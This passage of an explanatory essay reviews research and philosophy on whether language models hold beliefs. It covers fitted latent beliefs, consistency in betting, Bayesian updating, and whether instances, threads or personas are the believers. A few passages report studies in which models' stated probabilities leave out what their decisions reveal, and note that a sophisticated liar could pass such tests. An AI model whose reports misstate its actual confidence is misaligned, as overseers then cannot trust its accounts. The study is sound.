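Let α be 0, so that the model has no bias for or against testing. For our patient, logit(z) is −0.85. With a threshold of 20 per cent, logit(t) is −1.39, so the difference in brackets is 0.54. With a threshold of 33.3 per cent, logit(t) is −0.69 and the difference is −0.15. A model with a β of 10 would test him 99.5 per cent of the time under the first instruction and 18 per cent under the second. A model with a β of 1 would test him 63 and 46 per cent of the time. Both models have the same belief about the patient, but the model with a β of 1 follows its instructions much more loosely.

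### Why the rule has to be simple

If the rule could take any form, one number could fit any behaviour. Suppose a model answered 16 questions about a patient by tossing coins. We could write each yes as 1 and each no as 0, join them into a number such as 0.1001101…, and let the rule for the seventh question be "say yes if the seventh digit is 1". This number would reproduce every answer even though it had nothing to do with kidney disease.

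Predicting answers we haven't yet seen would expose the coin-tosser, because 15 tosses give no information about the sixteenth. But it wouldn't expose a model that, say, tested only patients whose z was between 0.10 and 0.20 or between 0.60 and 0.70. We could predict its decisions perfectly, yet have no reason to call z a degree of belief that the patient is ill. Smolin and Wilder exclude such models by requiring β to be positive, so that a higher z always makes a yes more likely.

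Wilder argues more generally in a blog post that raw predictability isn't enough for belief, and that we can make sense of any behaviour by attributing sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences. So we need some standard of how a reasonable believer would act, even though neither people nor models fully meet it. McCarthy's conditions for a good belief predicate set a similar standard for the thermostat. For example, they ruled out a predicate on which it heated a room that it believed was too hot.

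Smolin and Wilder also checked whether the rule was too simple by trying two looser versions. One let the chance of a yes rise with z along a more flexible curve, and the other gave each patient two latent numbers instead of one. Neither predicted noticeably better. The second result is reassuring, because they would probably have needed two numbers for a model like the one that calculated with an inverse-cube law of gravity but rejected the law when looking for mistakes.

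### Three ways to pose the same decision

A prompt can specify how bad each kind of mistake would be, or include a bet, instead of stating a threshold. If missing a case of kidney disease is r times as bad as testing a healthy person, it is worth testing anyone whose probability of disease is above 1 ÷ (r + 1). The same threshold applies to a bet that wins r points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if he doesn't.

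| How the prompt poses the decision | Threshold of 20% (r = 4) | Threshold of 33.3% (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated threshold | 0.30 is above 0.20, so test | 0.30 is below 0.333, so don't test |
| Costs of mistakes | Not testing costs 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 on average and testing costs 0.7, so test | Not testing costs 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and testing costs 0.7, so don't test |
| Bet that he is ill | Average result is 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 = +0.5, so accept | Average result is 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 = −0.1, so decline |

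The three versions are equivalent only for someone who cares about the average result. A cautious person might refuse a bet that gains half a point on average, but the refusal would reflect their attitude to risk, not their opinion of the patient's kidneys. Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether treating the bet differently is irrational.

### What nine models did

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three subjects. The first subject used patients from an American health survey. The second was Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify which players are secretly werewolves. The models judged a particular player from a transcript. In the third, the models read about a social-science experiment and predicted which of two groups would have the higher average result.

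For each case, the models answered 16 prompts. One prompt asked for a numerical probability, one for a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one for the range that contained the probability. The other 13 asked for yes-or-no decisions. One of these let the model decide when to act, and the other 12 posed the decision in each of the three ways at thresholds of 5, 10, 20 and 33.3 per cent.

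Smolin and Wilder fitted the rules to four-fifths of the cases and checked them on the remaining fifth. They estimated z from a model's three probability answers and used it to predict the model's 13 decisions, then estimated z from the decisions and predicted the answers. For the strong models, the predicted decisions had a concordance of about 0.8 to 0.95. A concordance of 0.9 means that if a model decided to test one patient and not another, the prediction gave the tested patient the higher chance of a test in 90 per cent of such pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predicted answers accounted for about 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the actual answers. Weaker models were much harder to predict.

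In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder fitted the rule to two of the three ways of posing the decision and predicted the answers to the third. They also did this with the three subjects. The predictions remained very accurate for the most capable models but became significantly worse for the others. This is probably the best evidence that z works like a belief. If we know that Maria thinks the room is too cold, we can guess whether she will close a window even if we have never seen her near one. Someone who knew only a model's habits with one kind of prompt would have no basis for predicting its answers to another.

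The weaker models also acted at different thresholds on equivalent prompts. Many needed a higher z to accept a bet than to act when the same threshold was posed in another way. Such a model might put the risk at 60 per cent but refuse a bet that wins two points or loses one, even though the bet is worth taking at any risk above 33.3 per cent. Smolin and Wilder suggest that the model may still have a degree of belief, because its answers all rise and fall with z, but that it doesn't necessarily hold this belief as a probability. Similarly, a person can be more confident that it will rain than that the train will be late, but give poor estimates of both probabilities. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models.

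A single stated probability was a surprisingly good substitute for the full calculation, recovering over 90 per cent of its predictive performance in the best models. Smolin and Wilder measure this performance as the improvement over guessing. For instance, if estimating z from all the other answers gives a concordance of 0.90, and using the stated probability alone gives 0.87, the share recovered is (0.87 − 0.50) ÷ (0.90 − 0.50), or about 93 per cent. For these models and tasks, a single report of confidence is therefore a good guide to what the model will decide, although Keeling and Street had good reason to distrust such reports, which can change from one attempt to the next.

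### Reasoning that changes the belief

The prompts told the models to reason before answering, so a model might reach different conclusions about the same patient on different occasions. To test this, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each reason five separate times about each of 30 cases per subject. They then restarted the model five times from the end of each piece of reasoning and asked for a probability, which gave 750 answers per model and subject.

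About half of the variation in a model's answers about the same case came from differences in the reasoning it had written before answering. Suppose it gives our patient probabilities of 0.10 and 0.30 after one piece of reasoning, and 0.30 and 0.50 after another. The averages are 0.20 and 0.40, each 0.10 from the overall average of 0.30. Each answer is also 0.10 from the average for its piece of reasoning, so the reasoning accounts for half of the variance. This calculation does not include differences between patients.

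In a second version, the models answered all 16 prompts after each of 20 pieces of reasoning. Answers usually predicted one another better, sometimes much better, when they followed the same reasoning than when they followed different reasoning about the same patient. But even answers that followed different reasoning typically predicted one another somewhat. So part of what we would call the belief is common to every copy of the model that reads the patient's details, and part belongs to an instance, which is a model together with the text in its context window. Neither of the two models was among the strongest, so the split could be different in stronger models.

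### Bets against the model's own forecasts

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found much less agreement between models' statements and their actions in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. They tested seven older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They first obtained each model's probability that an event would happen. In a separate prompt, they gave the model a market probability and $100, and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. A model that had given an event a 30 per cent chance should bet against the event if the market put it at 45 per cent.

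No model bet on the side that its own forecast favoured more than 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models often bet on the wrong side in a majority of cases. Most of the models could bet correctly, since all but one always chose the right side when the event was a fair coin toss and the market price was 25 or 75 per cent. Their bets also weren't random, since Pal and colleagues told the models to maximise their winnings in some prompts and to be more careful with their capital in others, and a model's choices of side under the two instructions had a correlation of around 90 per cent.

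This pattern suggests that something stable, other than the probability the researchers had measured, may have guided the bets. The betting prompt asked the model to form its own estimate, which might have differed from the earlier one. One of the two methods of measuring forecasts required a one-letter answer with no reasoning, whereas the model could reason before betting. Smolin and Wilder's experiment shows how much reasoning can matter. Seeing the market price is a weaker explanation, because a forecaster who moved from 30 per cent part of the way towards a price of 45 per cent would still bet on the same side. The example betting prompt in Pal and colleagues' paper also shows only a bet on "Yes", which may have nudged the models towards "Yes".

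Pal and colleagues also found inconsistency in two other settings. Models that could look up the answers to trivia questions tended to search more when their confidence was low, but the relationship was only moderate, and close to zero for some models. In the third experiment, the researchers told a model that its answer was wrong and recorded whether it kept that answer. On a scale where 1 means that a model always held on to confident answers more often than doubtful ones, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. Well-calibrated models, whose 70 per cent forecasts come true about 70 per cent of the time, were hardly more consistent than the rest.

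Researchers also disagree about whether models abstain when they should. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) finds that models' stated confidence is informative, but that they keep answering when wrong answers are heavily penalized and they would do better to abstain. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) concludes that models' decisions about which tasks to attempt are approximately rational given the chances of success they report. The two studies used different standards of rationality. The first judged decisions by the penalties in the prompt, while the second allowed any preferences on which more money is better. A model that attempts tasks too readily could therefore fail the first standard and meet the second with the same beliefs about its chances of success.

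Actions depend on desires as well as beliefs, which is an old problem. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a separate paper in which Yamin and colleagues found that models tend to fall back on their own preferences when a user specifies different ones. A model that refuses a good bet may therefore have the right belief about the patient but misunderstand what it is supposed to maximise.

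### Decisions that reveal more than the stated probability

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces two tests that don't require knowing a model's goals. Wilder also worked on this paper, and Smolin and Wilder built on its theory.

The first test is whether the model's stated probability includes everything its decisions reveal about the patient. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent chance of being ill, and diagnoses 40 of them as ill. If 20 of those 40 are ill, and 10 of the other 60 are, then 30 per cent is correct for the whole group. But the model somehow distinguished between the two groups when it made its diagnoses, and its stated probability left this out. Yamin and colleagues say that such models must "know more than they say".

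They tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on diagnosing heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and crying in children. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out, or decline to decide. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions contained information that the stated probabilities lacked. Taking the decision into account reduced the error in predicting whether a patient was ill by an average of 5 to 6 per cent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. Smolin and Wilder ran a similar check with z in place of the stated probability and found that, on their own measure, highly capable models left out little information, less than 5 per cent.

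In the second test, a higher stated probability should move a model towards decisions that would be better if the patient were ill. This clearly happened in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in one, Llama 4 Scout on fever. The other six were compatible with the requirement but showed no definite increase.

A model that passed both tests would behave as some roughly rational agent with the stated belief might. Yamin and colleagues say this means only that they have failed to refute the model's report. A sufficiently sophisticated liar could also pass both tests.

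### Probabilities that don't add up

A model's stated probabilities can guide its decisions and still contradict one another. Suppose a model gives our patient a 50 per cent chance of kidney disease if he used to smoke and a 10 per cent chance if he never did, and rates the two histories as equally likely. His overall risk must then be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 30 per cent. If the model puts it at 20 per cent, no consistent set of probabilities can include all its estimates.

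Yamin and colleagues tested their models for this sort of consistency. The models typically did substantially worse than a standard statistical method trained on the true figures, and those whose decisions best matched their stated probabilities weren't necessarily more consistent in this sense. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats such consistency as a precondition for interpreting a model's answers as probabilities. It describes a test that asks questions about future events in separate conversations, which makes the test demanding because a model can check a new answer against an old one only if both are in its context window.

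Models also have to revise their probabilities when new evidence arrives. Suppose our patient has a blood marker that appears in 80 per cent of people with the disease and 20 per cent of people without it. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for such revisions, raises his probability of disease from 0.30 to 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.14), or 0.63. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured how far models depart from this rule when they take in evidence in different ways. Some ways produced nearly Bayesian revisions, while with others the model seemed to follow a rule of thumb it had learned.

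The rule of thumb often led to better results on the task than exact Bayesian calculation did. Chen and colleagues conclude that some of the models' probability estimates are wrong. For example, a model might wrongly put the marker's frequency in healthy people at 60 per cent. With that figure, Bayes' theorem would raise our patient's probability of disease only to 0.36, and a crude habit of raising the estimate a lot whenever the marker appears could get closer to the correct figure. So a departure from Bayes' theorem makes a model's beliefs inconsistent with one another, but removing it could make some of those beliefs less accurate.

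### How far the findings conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Concordance depends only on how z ranks the patients. If a model accepts the bet only for patients with a z above 0.80, z predicts its bets perfectly, even though the odds make the bet worth taking once z reaches 0.34. Pal and colleagues would count each refused bet between 0.34 and 0.80 as a contradiction. Both results would be correct, because the model's bets would depend on its belief consistently, but not in the way the instructions required.

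Chen and colleagues' findings don't conflict with Smolin and Wilder's either. Smolin and Wilder estimate a separate z for each patient, so they don't test whether a model's beliefs about smokers, non-smokers and people in general are consistent, or whether it revises them correctly. A doctor can make sensible decisions about every patient and still give inconsistent answers to a statistics quiz. We would say that she has beliefs about her patients but isn't very good at probability. Her errors would matter more if she had to add up her estimates to decide how many dialysis machines the hospital needs, since errors that don't affect any one patient's treatment could make the total very wrong.

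Two studies have produced conflicting results on whether models act on the probabilities they state. Smolin and Wilder find that the strongest models mostly do, and that consistency improves fairly steadily with capability. Pal and colleagues find that consistency is only moderately linked to performance on the task, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models. The studies have no models in common, so the results may differ because newer models are more consistent. Differences in the tasks may also matter. Repeating the betting experiment with GPT-5.6 Terra, and letting it reason as much before forecasting as before betting, would help separate these explanations.

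All of Smolin and Wilder's tasks involve a single decision, and they say other kinds of task still need testing. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that in long strategic games, models at first revised their beliefs roughly as Bayes' theorem requires, but drifted away from it as the game went on. A model's beliefs may therefore be harder to infer late in a long negotiation than when it makes a single decision from a patient's file.

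### A risk calculator that would pass the test

We could write a short program that calculates a patient's risk from his age and medical history, compares it with whatever threshold, costs or odds the user enters, and prints a decision. That one risk figure would predict all the program's answers about the patient, so the program would do better on Smolin and Wilder's test than any of the nine models. Few people would say that the program believes our patient is probably healthy. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that they are evidence of belief.

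A sceptic could also argue that z measures something other than a belief that the patient is ill. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that a model's stated confidence depends more on its readiness to commit to an answer than on how likely the answer is to be right. In the kidney prompts, "yes" is always the better answer if the patient is ill, whether it means testing him or accepting the bet. So z could in principle make the model state higher numbers and say yes more often without representing a belief that he is ill. Offering a bet that the patient is healthy would help distinguish these explanations. As z rose, a model that believed he was ill should become less willing to accept this bet, while a model that was just readier to say yes should become more willing.

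If z passed that test too, an interpretationist would ask the sceptic what was still missing. The sceptic might want an internal representation that produces the decisions. Researchers can look for one by probing the model's activations and altering them, and Smolin and Wilder see their work as a way to specify the behaviour that such a representation would have to explain. If the sceptic wants something that no experiment could detect, the interpretationist will say that they now disagree only about the word "belief".

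The interpretationist can answer the calculator example with Dennett's requirement that beliefs explain a system better than its design does. The calculator fails this requirement, as the office lighting program did, because its formula already predicts everything it will do. Nobody can predict a language model's advice by reading its billions of parameters, but z predicts it quite well, even for subjects and kinds of prompt that weren't used to fit the rule.

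But this makes belief depend on what researchers can work out, as Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity condition might. If researchers found a short formula that predicted the model's answers from its activations, the model would apparently stop having beliefs. An interpretationist could avoid this by dropping Dennett's requirement and saying that the pattern in the model's behaviour is enough for belief. But the calculator's behaviour has the same pattern, so the calculator would then also have a belief about the patient. McCarthy would probably have accepted this, since he was willing to say that his thermostat believed the room was too cold.

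## A chatbot in conversation: what has the belief, and is it belief at all

Smolin and Wilder gave a model the same details about a patient in every prompt. People who use chatbots give them different and sometimes conflicting information. Suppose Ana tells a chatbot that her town's library moved to Station Road last month, after the model's training cutoff. In another conversation, Ben tells the same chatbot that the council cancelled the move and the library is still on Mill Lane. Each then asks where to return a book. The chatbot sends Ana to Station Road and Ben to Mill Lane. Does it believe that the library has moved?

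Both "it" and "believe" are unclear here. A company runs one trained model on many computers, in thousands of conversations at once. In each conversation the model writes the words of some character, usually a helpful assistant. Philosophers have proposed several of these as the holder of a chatbot's beliefs, and the answer about the library depends on which one is chosen.

| What might have the belief | What it is | What it believes about the library |
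|---|---|---|
| The model | The trained parameters and the design of the network | Nothing definite, because its answer depends on the conversation |
| A piece of hardware | The chips that run the model at a given time | Nothing definite, because the same chips may be handling both conversations |
| A virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware | Ana's instance believes that it has moved, and Ben's believes that it hasn't |
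| A thread | A series of instances, each of which takes over the conversation from the last | The same as for instances, but the belief can outlast a change of model |
| A persona in one conversation | The stretch of a conversation in which the model keeps to one character | The same as for instances, until the character changes |
| A persona across conversations | The mechanisms in the model that produce one character wherever it appears | One believer holds both beliefs, each in a different conversation |

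### Parameters, chips and threads

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that people who talk to a chatbot are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) list in *Where is the Mind?* five things Chalmers looks for in such an entity. It should really process the user's words and produce the replies, last through the conversation, have coherent beliefs and desires, have the ones it appears to have, and be a single system.

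The model itself does badly on this list. It is an abstract function that could exist without ever running, and it behaves so differently in different conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it. Its parameters also don't change while people talk to it, so if anything has learned from Ana that the library moved, it isn't the model.

Hardware changes from moment to moment, but it doesn't correspond one-to-one with conversations. A company might process Ana's first message in New York, her second in Texas and her third in California. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, adds that clusters of chips often interweave the calculations for many replies, so the same chip could be processing Ana's and Ben's replies together.

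The philosopher Jonathan Birch concludes that the companion that people seem to meet in a chatbot is a "persisting interlocutor illusion". He imagines a patient who sees a different doctor at every appointment. One doctor offers to write full transcripts and says that the next doctor will then count as the same person. Nobody would accept this, and Birch thinks that the transcript of a chat doesn't unite the separate steps of a conversation either.

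*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* answers Birch with an example from Chalmers. The shopping cart on a retailer's website exists on many computers, yet it is a real virtual object that keeps its contents until the customer changes them. The cart shows that something can persist without staying on one machine, but it only has to keep a list, and a believer presumably has to keep more. The essay also points out that Birch's doctors have different brains and spent the morning differently. A closer parallel to a chatbot would be a series of doctors with identical brains and histories.

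### What passes from one word to the next

Beckmann and Butlin think much more carries over from one token to the next. When a model processes a token, it stores some of the results and uses them when processing every later token. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers.

Some of the information passed from one step to the next resembles a plan. When researchers asked the language model Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a representation of the word "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line. It influenced each word until the line ended in "a starving rabbit". This representation did not appear in the transcript while Claude was writing the line, so Birch seems to be wrong that the transcript is almost all that joins one step to the next.

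The same mechanism gives Beckmann and Butlin a reason to prefer virtual instances to threads. Some chatbots switch between a quick model and a slower reasoning model mid-conversation. The new model can't use the old one's stored results, so it reads the whole transcript and computes its own. If the switch came after the first two words of the rhyming line, the new model might plan a different ending, such as "habit". On the thread view, the interlocutor stays the same after the switch, but Beckmann and Butlin say that a second mind has replaced the first.

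Ana's claim about the library is in the transcript, so the new model would probably pick it up. But suppose the old model had also inferred from the way she wrote that Ana worked at the library, but never said so. The new model might not make this inference. Defenders of the thread view must then say that Ana's interlocutor lost a belief for no reason. Beckmann and Butlin avoid this conclusion, but their view implies that Ana has been talking to two minds, although she noticed nothing. They allow that someone could defend the thread view by comparing the switch to brain surgery, which a person can survive.

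Moving the same model to another computer causes less trouble. The model usually has to process the transcript again there too, but the stored results are almost exactly the same.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, extends the problem of switching to single tokens. He expects that if two models took turns producing one token each, their combined reply would still be coherent, though he hasn't tried it. He therefore thinks that if threads exist at all, each spans only a single token. That seems too short for a belief about the library, which has to last at least from when Ana tells the chatbot about the move until she asks where to go.

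The dispute may matter less for Ana and Ben than it first appears. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) interprets Chalmers as identifying the interlocutor with a virtual instance when one model handles the whole conversation, and with a thread only when several models do. If each conversation uses one model throughout, everyone who favours instances or threads can say there are two believers who disagree about the library.

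### When the chatbot plays a character

Chalmers has received hundreds of emails from people who have come to regard a chatbot as at least a colleague. They often give it a name (Chalmers uses "Aura" as a stand-in) and say that it emerged over weeks of conversation and has beliefs of its own. Congdon objects that a single instruction from the user can turn such a companion into a villain, or into something that only outputs computer code. After such a change, it is unclear whether the user is still talking to the same thing.

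Research on personas makes the question a little easier to study. Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" to mean a stable character that can be recognised again and has broadly coherent beliefs and values. They describe an experiment by Christina Lu and colleagues, who had three models play 275 characters, from analysts to ghosts, and recorded the activations for each. It took 4 directions in one model, 8 in another and 19 in the third to account for 70 per cent of the variation among the characters. The main direction ran from roles like teacher and librarian, which are close to the usual assistant, to roles like ghost and demon. In a conversation that encouraged talk of a model's own experience, the model's activations drifted away from the assistant's end as claims to be conscious began to appear in its replies.

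Beckmann and Butlin then tried to change the character without changing the text. They took an Aura-like conversation and altered only the activations stored from the model's earlier replies, pushing them towards the assistant character. When asked who it was, the unaltered model called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten, while the altered model called itself a language model every time. They describe the result as preliminary, and it comes from a single model, but it suggests that the character persists partly through these stored activations and not just through the text the model rereads.

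This gives us two further candidates for the believer. One is the persona in a single conversation. On this view, if Ana's assistant drifts into being Aura, one mind ends and another begins. The new mind would already believe the library had moved, because it can access everything stored earlier. Beckmann and Butlin count this replacement of one mind by another as a drawback of the view. They mention Phineas Gage, a railroad worker whose personality changed drastically after an iron rod went through his brain. His acquaintances said he was "no longer Gage", but most people would say he was the same man with a different character.

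The other candidate is the persona wherever it appears, so Ana and Ben are talking to the same helpful assistant. This fits how a user might feel if the company deleted her account and she got the same model to be Aura again. She would probably think she had to some extent got Aura back. But on this view the assistant believes both that the library has moved and that it hasn't. Beckmann and Butlin reply that people believe different things at different times because they have had different experiences, and that a mind with many separate branches could likewise believe different things in different conversations. That may be right, but predicting what the assistant will tell Ana still requires knowing what it believes in Ana's branch, which amounts to attributing the belief to the virtual instance.

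Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, also disagree with Birch about characters. They argue that characters can plausibly be treated as continuing minds with beliefs, desires and intentions, and not just as something users imagine.

A model can also play a role without changing what it treats as true. Suppose Ben asks the chatbot to be a Victorian sea captain, and in that role it says that whales are fish. Beckmann and Butlin cite a 2026 study by Sturgeon and colleagues in which playing historical figures left models' representations of truth largely intact. Training that made models malicious in general changed those representations more. If a probe still classifies "whales are mammals" as true while the chatbot speaks as the captain, it is natural to describe the captain as an act. That description is harder to defend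 if the probe's result changes along with the chatbot's words. Another study, by Lampinen and colleagues, found that the direction marking claims as true could depend on the persona, so the description may fit some characters and not others.

### Choosing the believer that predicts best

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025), as summarised by Beckmann and Butlin, have a more general way of choosing what has the belief. They take an interpretationist view and look for whatever we can predict by attributing to it a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system more finely than we need to.

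We can't predict what Ana will hear by saying that the model believes both that the library has moved and that it hasn't. But if we say that Ana's instance wants to help her and believes that the library is on Station Road, we can predict that it will suggest the bus there and warn her if the road is closed. If every sentence had its own believer, their agreement about the library would be a coincidence. So Goldstein and Lederman favour treating the instance as the believer. They say that an instance desires to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to achieve any goals in its prompt. Beckmann and Butlin object that this would not predict Aura, which can appear even when nobody has given the model a new goal. They argue that adding a few personas would improve the predictions without complicating the account much.

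McCarthy's notation allows for part of this answer. His B(s,p) is true when a machine in state s believes p, so a machine can believe opposite things in different states. But he was thinking of machines in one state at a time. A data centre talking to Ana and Ben at once has a single overall state, which someone has to divide up before the rule is useful.

For many beliefs the choice makes no difference. The chatbot would tell both Ana and Ben that Oslo is in Norway, and in most roles it would rely on this when giving travel advice, so it is equally reasonable to say that the model, an instance, a thread or the assistant believes it. The choice matters when a belief depends on what one user has said or on which character the model is playing.

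### Shanahan's caution and Mallory's make-believe

Even if we settle on Ana's instance as the thing that would have the belief, some philosophers would still refuse to say that it believes anything. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) warns that words such as "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are. Shanahan's later clarification, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), allows that it is perfectly natural to talk loosely about a chatbot's beliefs. His case rests on the premise that "belief" properly applies to creatures whose behaviour changes when they find things out by interacting with the world. A chatbot that only receives and produces text can't, for example, check whether a pot is full of water.

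The best reply starts from Shanahan's own view that the need for caution gradually lessens as a system gains the ability to see images, retrieve web pages or run code. Suppose the chatbot opens the library's website, reads that the move never happened, and tells Ana that she was misinformed. It has found something out and changed its behaviour, although it has only exchanged one piece of text for another. Ana's grandmother, who heard about the move in a letter, can't check it from her armchair any more than a chatbot without web access can, yet nobody doubts that she believes it. Shanahan could answer that she has spent her life finding things out in other ways. That is a good reason to treat a bare language model differently from her, but it weakens with each ability that engineers add.

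Fictionalists think we can still say that the chatbot thinks the library has moved, as long as we are pretending. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats our dealings with chatbots as a kind of make-believe that can still teach us about the world. Similarly, people say that a town is on the heel of Italy because pretending that Italy has a heel is a handy way to say where the town is. For Mallory, a chatbot's sentences have meaning only within the make-believe.

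His premise is that sentences get their literal meaning from the intentions or conventions of whoever produces them, and that chatbots have no such intentions and follow no such conventions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend a similar argument in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025). If they are right, "The library is on Station Road" isn't an assertion when a chatbot produces it, so it can't be a sincere one.

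The planned rhyme is some evidence that models have states that work like intentions, but it doesn't refute the argument, because planning to end a line with "rabbit" isn't the same as intending to tell someone about a rabbit. A better reply is that belief doesn't require meaningful speech. Fido says nothing, but the child can still be right about where Fido thinks the bone is. Fictionalists also have to explain why this particular make-believe works. Talk of Italy's heel is useful because the coast is shaped like a boot. If pretending that Ana's instance believes in the move lets us predict its directions, inferences and corrections, some feature of the instance must explain why, and an interpretationist would say that having this feature is all there is to believing.

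### Three ways of saying yes

In Schwitzgebel's dispositional approach, which he calls superficialism, belief depends on the overall pattern of dispositions, whatever machinery produces it. It would therefore matter whether Ana's instance kept using Station Road as the location when she asked for a map, a bus route and the new opening hours, but not that the instance consists of calculations spread over three data centres.

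An obvious objection is that companies train chatbots to imitate people. Chandaria and colleagues point out that a system built to reproduce human behaviour will show the usual signs of consciousness whether or not it is conscious, which makes those signs poor evidence. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats behaviour as evidence of something hidden, but less so for a superficialist about belief, because a thorough enough imitation of the whole pattern would be an instance of it. A superficialist can still object that the imitation may not be thorough. A chatbot might say all the right things about the library and then plan a route for Ana that goes to Mill Lane.

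Goldstein and Levinstein give a more tentative yes. They ask whether a language model has internal representations of the world and stable enough dispositions to act. They are fairly confident about the representations, and reply to sceptics who say that a system trained only on text can't represent anything beyond text. Their case depends on whether the model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as the pursuit of goals. They find the behaviour of models in games suggestive, but conclude that "the data is not decisive".

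Ana and Ben each talked the model into a different answer with a sentence of new information. A critic might say that a model so easily persuaded doesn't seem to have a stable view, but a sensible librarian in another town would also have believed whichever of them she spoke to. The critic would have a stronger case if Ana's instance changed its answer when she merely reworded the question. The strongest models in Smolin and Wilder's study did well on a test of roughly this kind, which gives Goldstein and Levinstein's yes more support than it had when they wrote.

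Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go furthest, arguing in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that advanced chatbots have beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions in the full sense. They start with ordinary observations, such as that the chatbot answered Ana's question, rather than with a theory of mind or with how the network works. They reason that whoever answers questions generally knows things, and whoever knows something believes it. In their view, critics who list things that chatbots lack, such as a body, have to show that believers need them.

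The argument depends on taking "answered" literally. A recorded message also answers people who ring the library to ask when it opens, and we don't infer that the recording knows the opening hours. Cappelen and Dever can say that a chatbot answers an enormous range of questions, including ones that nobody foresaw. That difference is relevant, but it concerns how flexible the system is, so it brings back the sort of theory about belief that they hoped to do without. A fictionalist will add that "answered" was already part of the make-believe. To resist this, Cappelen and Dever need some reason to think that people who say a chatbot "answered" are speaking literally, unlike people who say that a thermostat tells the furnace to come on.

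### Whether a believer has to be conscious

For Schwitzgebel, the dispositions that make up a belief include tendencies to have certain experiences, such as feeling surprised at finding the old library building open. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use the name "narrow dispositionalism" for accounts that count behaviour and thinking but leave out feelings. Suppose Ana's instance gives her the right directions, works out that she needs a different bus, and writes "That's surprising" when she reports that the old building is open, but has no experiences. On a narrow account it can clearly believe that the library has moved, but on Schwitzgebel's its lack of experiences makes it at best a borderline case, even if there is no dispute about what it does.

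The main reason for counting experience as part of belief is that some beliefs don't show in behaviour, such as those of a Muscovite who privately disapproved of Stalin's purges. But a narrow account can also count his silent judgements and the conclusions he drew from them, as long as they belong to his thinking, and leave out only what they felt like. People also go on believing that there are eight planets while they are asleep, so any experience a belief requires can be absent most of the time.

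Anyone who thinks belief requires experience needs to know whether chatbots have any. Chandaria and colleagues combined evidence about current language models with different assumptions about which features matter for consciousness. Depending on the assumptions, their credence that such a model is conscious ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8. They warn that this range shows how much the result depends on the assumptions and isn't an estimate of the probability. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel argues that experts don't know whether AI systems are conscious and that society won't know either. So we can't tell how good a candidate for belief Ana's instance is on his own account. The difficulty with Juliet is different, because we can describe her experiences fully and still not settle what she believes.

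Requiring consciousness could also change which thing we say has the belief. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Birch thinks that only two things connected with a language model could plausibly be conscious: the hardware, and a single pass through the network, which produces one token. The pass that produces "Station" is over before the model gets to "Road", and the hardware may be serving Ben as well. If Birch is right and belief requires experience, something in the data centre could be conscious without anything there believing what Ana said. Cappelen and Dever leave consciousness out of their argument, and Keeling and Street take no position on whether characters have it.

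### What quasi-belief leaves open

Chalmers proposes the term "quasi-belief", which people can use without taking sides on whether a chatbot has beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief that p if its behaviour makes it interpretable as believing p, under an appropriate scheme of interpretation. Interpretationists define belief itself this way. Chalmers only stipulates what the new term means, and leaves open whether a quasi-belief is a belief.

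Shanahan, Mallory, and Cappelen and Dever could all accept that Ana's instance quasi-believes that the library has moved. They could then discuss what the instance will tell her without first settling what belief is. This is useful in the same way as McCarthy's description of a time-sharing system as believing that a user has had his turn.

The drawback is that even very simple systems can have quasi-beliefs, which is why Chalmers calls them "cheap". A robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the apartment has a certain shape. Congdon complains that even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, might quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, and that the difference between ELIZA and a modern chatbot doesn't feel like one of degree. He thinks philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a language model has a belief or only a quasi-belief. Chalmers never claimed that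 the term would decide this, so Congdon's complaint amounts to saying that Chalmers should have gone further.

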